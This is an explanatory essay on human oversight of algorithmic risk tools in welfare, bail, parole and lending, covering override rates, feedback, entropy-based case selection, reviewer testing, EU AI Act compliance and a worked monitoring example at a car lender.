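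Reviewers who rarely override a system may agree with it, or they may feel unable to disagree. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time, but that figure does not show why. An institution could find out by asking reviewers, in confidence, what they would have decided in a sample of cases if the choice had been theirs alone. If they would have overridden 15% of recommendations but actually overrode 5%, something is stopping them from acting on their own judgment.

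Staff with full authority may still lack a reason to use it. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices when the two did not match. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but many processed them without a proper review. The EDPS blames internal targets that rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy.

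Punishing overrides that turn out badly has a similar effect. Suppose a judge correctly estimates that 100 defendants each have a 10% risk of rearrest, though the tool estimates 40%, and releases them all. About ten will still be rearrested. If each rearrest brings her a reprimand or a hostile headline, she will learn to follow the tool, even though she was right about the group. A court that wants justified overrides has to evaluate her on all 100 releases. It can check whether it penalizes overrides by comparing how it treated judges after bad outcomes when they had followed the tool and when they had overridden it.

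### Feedback

The evidence on feedback is mixed. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) describes an online experiment that Walter ran with Biermann and Horton. Explaining a biased algorithm to participants helped more of them identify the bias but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback on past decisions improved both. But Green and Chen found that telling people the outcome after every case made their forecasts worse.

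The kind of feedback may explain the difference. A judge can learn very little from a single outcome about whether a 40% risk estimate was accurate. She could learn more from a yearly summary showing, for example, that 12 of the 60 people she released against advice missed court, when the tool had predicted 24. No study cited here tested such summaries with real judges. A court could do so by sending them to a random half of its judges and comparing the two groups' later overrides. Walter expects feedback to work best where the algorithm, the task and the decision-maker stay the same, so it would probably help less at a lender that replaces its model every few months.

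### Which cases go to a person

Reviewers' time is limited, so an institution has to choose what they look at. For example, a lender that has 10,000 applications and can pay for 1,000 hours of review has an average of six minutes per application.

| Cases sent to an officer | Number | Time for each | Mistakes that no officer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 6 minutes | None in theory, but six minutes may be too short to find them |
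| Refusals | 2,000 | 30 minutes | Loans to people who cannot repay |
| Cases where the model is unsure | 1,500 | 40 minutes | Mistakes the model makes confidently |
| Appeals | 100 | 10 hours | Wrongful refusals of people who do not appeal |

For a given budget, reviewing refusals protects applicants best. Appeals work well for applicants who know that their address details are wrong, but not for those who give up after the first letter. Sending an officer only the cases where the model is uncertain can miss errors in the data. If a tenant of nine years is recorded as having lived at her address for eight months, the model cannot detect the mistake and may refuse her with high confidence.

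A lender can also have officers check a random sample of all decisions. The EDPS notes that such checks usually happen after the decision has taken effect and don't help people outside the sample. They are mainly useful for measuring how often other reviews miss errors. Combining a small sample with a review of every refusal would be sensible.

### When the model is unsure

Sending uncertain cases to people can also treat groups unequally. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined two ways of handling uncertain predictions in consumer credit and in forecasts of reoffending. Under what they call selective abstention, the officer decides without seeing the prediction. Under selective friction, the officer sees the prediction with a yellow flag.

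They measure doubt by entropy. If p is the predicted chance of default, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

The entropy H of a yes-or-no prediction, measured in bits, is 0 when the predicted probability p is 0% or 100% and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is 50%. A lender that intervenes whenever H is above 0.88 will intervene when p is between about 30% and 70%.

Suppose there are 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Most people in group A have long credit histories. Many in group B have short ones, perhaps because banks used to turn their parents away, so the model's predictions for them cluster in the middle. If 100 people from group A and 300 from group B fall in the doubtful range, applicants from group B are three times as likely to wait for a manual decision and to depend on which officer picks up the file, even though the abstention rule does not refer to either group.

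In British law this could be indirect discrimination, which covers neutral rules that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The lender would have to show that the rule was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Sargeant and colleagues think this would be difficult to show for abstention, because the lender could recalibrate the model or use flags instead. American lenders face less risk, since Regulation B now prohibits such a rule only if the lender intends the unequal effect.

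Flags are easier to defend because everybody gets the same process and the officer still has the model's prediction, but they can still do harm. Suppose the model tentatively recommends approval for 50 flagged applicants from group A and 150 from group B, and the flag makes officers nervous enough to refuse one in five of them. Group A loses 10 loans and group B loses 30, even though the officers treated every flagged applicant alike. The gap grows if officers are also quicker to doubt applicants from group B.

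The analysis is a legal argument about hypothetical models, so it cannot establish how often any of this happens. Its evidence that lenders' overrides seldom help disadvantaged groups comes from the mid-Atlantic study, which was about bail judges. Sargeant and colleagues call for research on whether flags lead to different override rates in different groups.

Entropy is also a rather crude way to choose cases for review. If a lender refuses anyone with more than a 15% chance of default, its closest decisions are near 15%, where entropy is only 0.61. A rule that sends cases to review only when entropy is above 0.88 would miss all of them. A prediction of 50% can mean either that the model has little information about the applicant, or that it has a lot and the applicant is as likely to default as to repay. A loan officer can help in the first case by asking for more documents, but probably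 can't help in the second.

### Judging first and giving reasons

An institution can ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the score. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite a 2024 study by Agudo and colleagues in which wrong advice swayed people less if it came after they had made up their minds. But correct advice may also sway them less. In the experiment with the Broward County defendants, participants answered first and then changed only 7.6% of their answers, though the tool was more accurate than they were.

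The case for having reviewers judge before they see the score is strongest when they have information of their own that the score might lead them to disregard, as a loan officer does after meeting the applicant. A bank that records its officers' judgments before and after they see the score can also check which way the score moved them and whether they were right to change their minds. A parole board has weeks to prepare and could do this in every case, but a bail judge with forty cases in a morning could do it in only a few.

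Many institutions require reasons for an override but not for agreement, which makes agreeing easier. Texas parole panels must give reasons either way. Sargeant and colleagues think that recording why a reviewer agreed or disagreed is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, though they add that nobody knows which kinds of record improve decisions. If a form accepts "file reviewed, recommendation appropriate", reviewers will soon write little else. It would be better to ask them for one fact they checked and its source in, say, a random tenth of agreements, so that they still have time to read the files.

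The other common suggestion is to add a second reviewer. The EDPS distinguishes between having a second person check the first one's decision and having two people decide without seeing each other's answers. Deciding separately prevents the first person from influencing the second. But while two reviewers catch more mistakes, they also make more.

Suppose a tool is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, and two reviewers each independently overturn 30% of its wrong recommendations and 5% of its right ones.

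| Rule | Errors fixed | Errors made | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Either of two reviewers can override | 102 | 78 | 24 |
| Both must agree to override | 18 | 2 | 16 |

Adding a second reviewer removes at most four more errors. Spending the money on better information for one reviewer would probably help more. Requiring both reviewers to agree on an override makes sense only where a bad override is much worse than a missed error.

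### Proof before adoption

Green surveyed 41 policies, found that they mostly assumed human review would be good, and proposes that government agencies justify an algorithm before adopting it. An agency would first ask whether it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the answer would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and whether the algorithm is trustworthy. A trustworthy algorithm is one that tests have shown to be accurate and fair, that predicts something the data measure properly, and that outsiders can inspect.

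| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy tool | Mainly people, with the tool only where research shows a benefit | People alone |
| Trustworthy tool | Mainly or only the tool | Mainly people, with the tool only where research shows a benefit |

Sentencing requires a lot of discretion, and when Loomis appealed, the COMPAS formula was secret and the tool had not been tested in Wisconsin. Under this scheme, the judge should not have seen the score. The case for showing judges the Public Safety Assessment at bail is stronger, because its formula is public and a bail judge is mostly making a forecast.

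If people will be working with the tool, the agency would then have to show that they can do so effectively. Green suggests testing laypeople in a laboratory first, which is quick and cheap, and then practitioners. The agency could adopt the tool only if these experiments suggested that it improved decisions, and only after the public or an elected body had approved the agency's written case. It would then keep monitoring how the tool is used, for instance by comparing overrides across racial groups. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires similar approval for surveillance technology. City departments cannot use it until the council has discussed a public report and voted.

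This puts the burden of proof on the people who want the tool and makes it harder for them to blame a clerk or a judge later. But it also protects the existing system from the same scrutiny. Judges without algorithms have never had to prove that they are accurate or fair, and if they are worse than the tool, every year of testing keeps the worse system in place. Public approval also has risks. In Pennsylvania, years of hearings produced a sentencing tool that judges did not find useful.

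The legal scholar Johann Laux worries that the people who check algorithms may be careless, biased or too close to the company they are checking. He borrows from democratic theory the idea that voters can trust a government partly because elections, courts and divided powers are designed to guard against abuse of that trust. Oversight of AI could have similar protections, which Laux calls institutionalised distrust.

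The EDPS sets out six principles. Organisations should justify their systems in detailed reports, and several people should share important decisions. Auditors should rotate so that they do not depend on one client, and each oversight body should have a narrow mandate. People harmed by a decision should be able to go to court. Organisations should also publish how their oversight works and the results of testing it.

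Some of these principles conflict, since an auditor who has to leave after three years takes much expertise with them. Laux also concedes that the scheme cannot guarantee safe systems, and the EDPS warns that it may not work where the organisation's norms are biased. If everyone at a bank assumes that applicants from a certain district are bad credit risks, a panel of three will not correct one officer's mistake.

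The EDPS recommends outside audits of the human reviewers as well as the software. These audits would cover how much reviewers rely on the software, how much time they have, and whether managers welcome challenges. The EDPS also recommends common measures of how well oversight works. Its document does not interpret the law, so it does not establish what a bank or court must do.

### Compulsory tests and their cost

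While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, Walter proposed a legal duty to test whether people can judge each high-risk system's advice and overrule it when necessary. In its simplest form, the test would compare outcomes under human review with what would have happened without it. If review did not prevent harm, the law would limit or prohibit reliance on human review. A stricter proposal, in an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, would require randomised trials and bar the deployment of systems whose biases reviewers could not prevent.

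The AI Act, passed in 2024, sets no minimum for the errors that reviewers must catch. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes ways to check compliance that range from checklists to studies of whether reviewers detect and correct bad outputs. A checklist is much cheaper, but the Polish employment offices could have ticked a box for "advisers can override" however rarely they did so. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the law concentrates on the companies that build systems, although a system's design and the setting in which it is used also cause people to trust it too much. Developers can add on-screen warnings, but they don't control parts of the setting such as a loan officer's caseload.

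Trials are expensive, mainly because they need many cases. A court would need about 6,000 cases with review and 6,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting that review cuts wrong decisions from 20% to 18%. The published interim analysis of the Dane County trial covered 1,891 cases in total. Small counties could pool their cases, but a result from one courthouse may not hold in another with different judges and a different workload.

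Delay is also a problem, because if the outcome is reoffending within two years, the vendor will have replaced the tool before the results are known. Courts also cannot observe what detained people would have done if released, so their outcome data stays incomplete however long they wait. Planting mistakes for reviewers to find avoids both problems, because the institution already knows the right answer. But this tests only whether reviewers notice false records or obvious misjudgements, not whether they forecast well.

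A reasonable compromise is to require planted cases everywhere, because they cost little, and randomised trials only for tools that many courts or lenders use. Institutions would still have to pay for reviewers' time. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban expect the cost of oversight to reduce the savings that agencies hope for, and think agencies should count it before they buy a tool. Doing so would help show whether the tool still saves money when people check it properly.

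### A year of monitoring at a car lender

Effective oversight requires ways of evaluating it, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight. A medium-sized lender could do most of this evaluation with records it already has. Suppose a lender receives 12,000 applications a year and its model recommends refusing 3,000 of them. Eight loan officers review all the recommended refusals and a random 1,500 of the 9,000 recommended approvals. The software assigns files to officers at random, so each gets a similar mix.

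The lender begins by counting overrides by direction and by group. If the law prevents it from asking about race, it has to estimate.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended refusals | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Officer approved instead | 360 (18%) | 90 (9%) |
| Recommended approvals reviewed | 1,000 | 500 |
| Officer refused instead | 40 (4%) | 35 (7%) |

Applicants from group B get half as much leniency as those from group A and nearly twice as much harshness. At group A's rate, 90 more group B applicants would have received a loan.

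The repayment data suggest a possible reason. The model predicted that 25% of the 450 people whom officers approved against its advice would default. After eighteen months, 81 of them (18%) have defaulted, which suggests that the officers chose fairly well. But the default rate is 20% for group A (72 of 360) and 10% for group B (9 of 90), so the officers seem to have demanded more from group B before making an exception. The difference does not prove this, because a few exceptionally safe borrowers could lower group B's average, and the lender should read the files before accusing anyone. The lender also has no repayment data on the 75 people whom officers refused against the model's advice.

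Next the lender compares its officers. Six approve between 12% and 18% of the applicants the model would refuse, one approves 2%, and another approves 31%. Either of the last two could be the best officer, so the lender looks at the test files. During the year each officer received 40 files in which a planted mistake had led to a wrong recommendation and 40 in which the recommendation was right. The software discards the officers' decisions on these files before they reach a customer.

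| | Wrong recommendations overturned | Right ones overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Officer who seldom overrides | 2 of 40 (5%) | 0 of 40 |
| Officer who overrides most | 20 of 40 (50%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| The other six | 122 of 240 (51%) | 18 of 240 (7.5%) |

The first officer is hardly reading the files. The second catches as many mistakes as anyone else but also overturns a third of the good recommendations. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, reviewers have to overturn wrong recommendations at more than four times the rate of right ones to correct more decisions than they spoil. The second officer overturns them at only 1.4 times the rate. Forty files is a small sample, so the officer's true catch rate could easily be 35% or 65%, but the gap between 14 of 40 and 18 of 240 is too large to be due to chance.

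The lender also needs to decide in advance when it will switch the model off. Suppose the model predicts that 10% of approved borrowers will default. Among 1,000 loans, the lender expects 100 defaults, and defaults would reach a limit of 130 by chance only about once in a thousand batches. Among 100 loans, the equivalent limit is 13, and defaults would reach it by chance about one time in five. A small lender therefore has to wait for more loans or accept false alarms.

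A sudden fall in overrides should also prompt an inquiry, as Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend, because it may mean that officers have stopped checking the model's decisions. Until the lender knows the cause, it should suspend automatic refusals but keep the model, which may be working well. Someone whose bonus does not depend on the number of loans should have the power to order the suspension. The lender must also keep enough staff who can assess applications without the model, or it will be unable to switch the model off.

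A court could adopt most of these measures. It would count overrides by judge, direction and the defendant's race, and check whether released defendants returned to court. It cannot put an invented defendant in front of a judge, but it could ask judges to decide old cases with an error planted in the file. It might suspend the tool if defendants missed hearings at a rate well above the tool's forecast. Elected judges may object to having their decisions tracked, and the published figures would need a warning that sentencing judges can have good reasons for an override that are unrelated to risk.

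Monitoring of this kind finds false records, inattentive or erratic reviewers, unequal leniency and a model that no longer fits its customers, all of which the institution can fix on its own authority. It may also reveal problems that the institution cannot fix. The American lending platform whose model overestimated women's risk could not correct the error by using gender, because credit law forbids it. In Virginia a court could measure how many extra points young offenders get for their age, but the legislature and the sentencing commission decide whether youth should count against them at sentencing. If two groups have different base rates, tracking will not equalise every error rate, so someone has to choose which error rate matters most and defend the choice in public.

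In Louisiana, the law denies parole hearings to prisoners with a moderate risk score. Training the parole board's members, giving them more time and testing them every month would not get a hearing for Calvin Alexander, one of these prisoners, unless the legislature changed the law.
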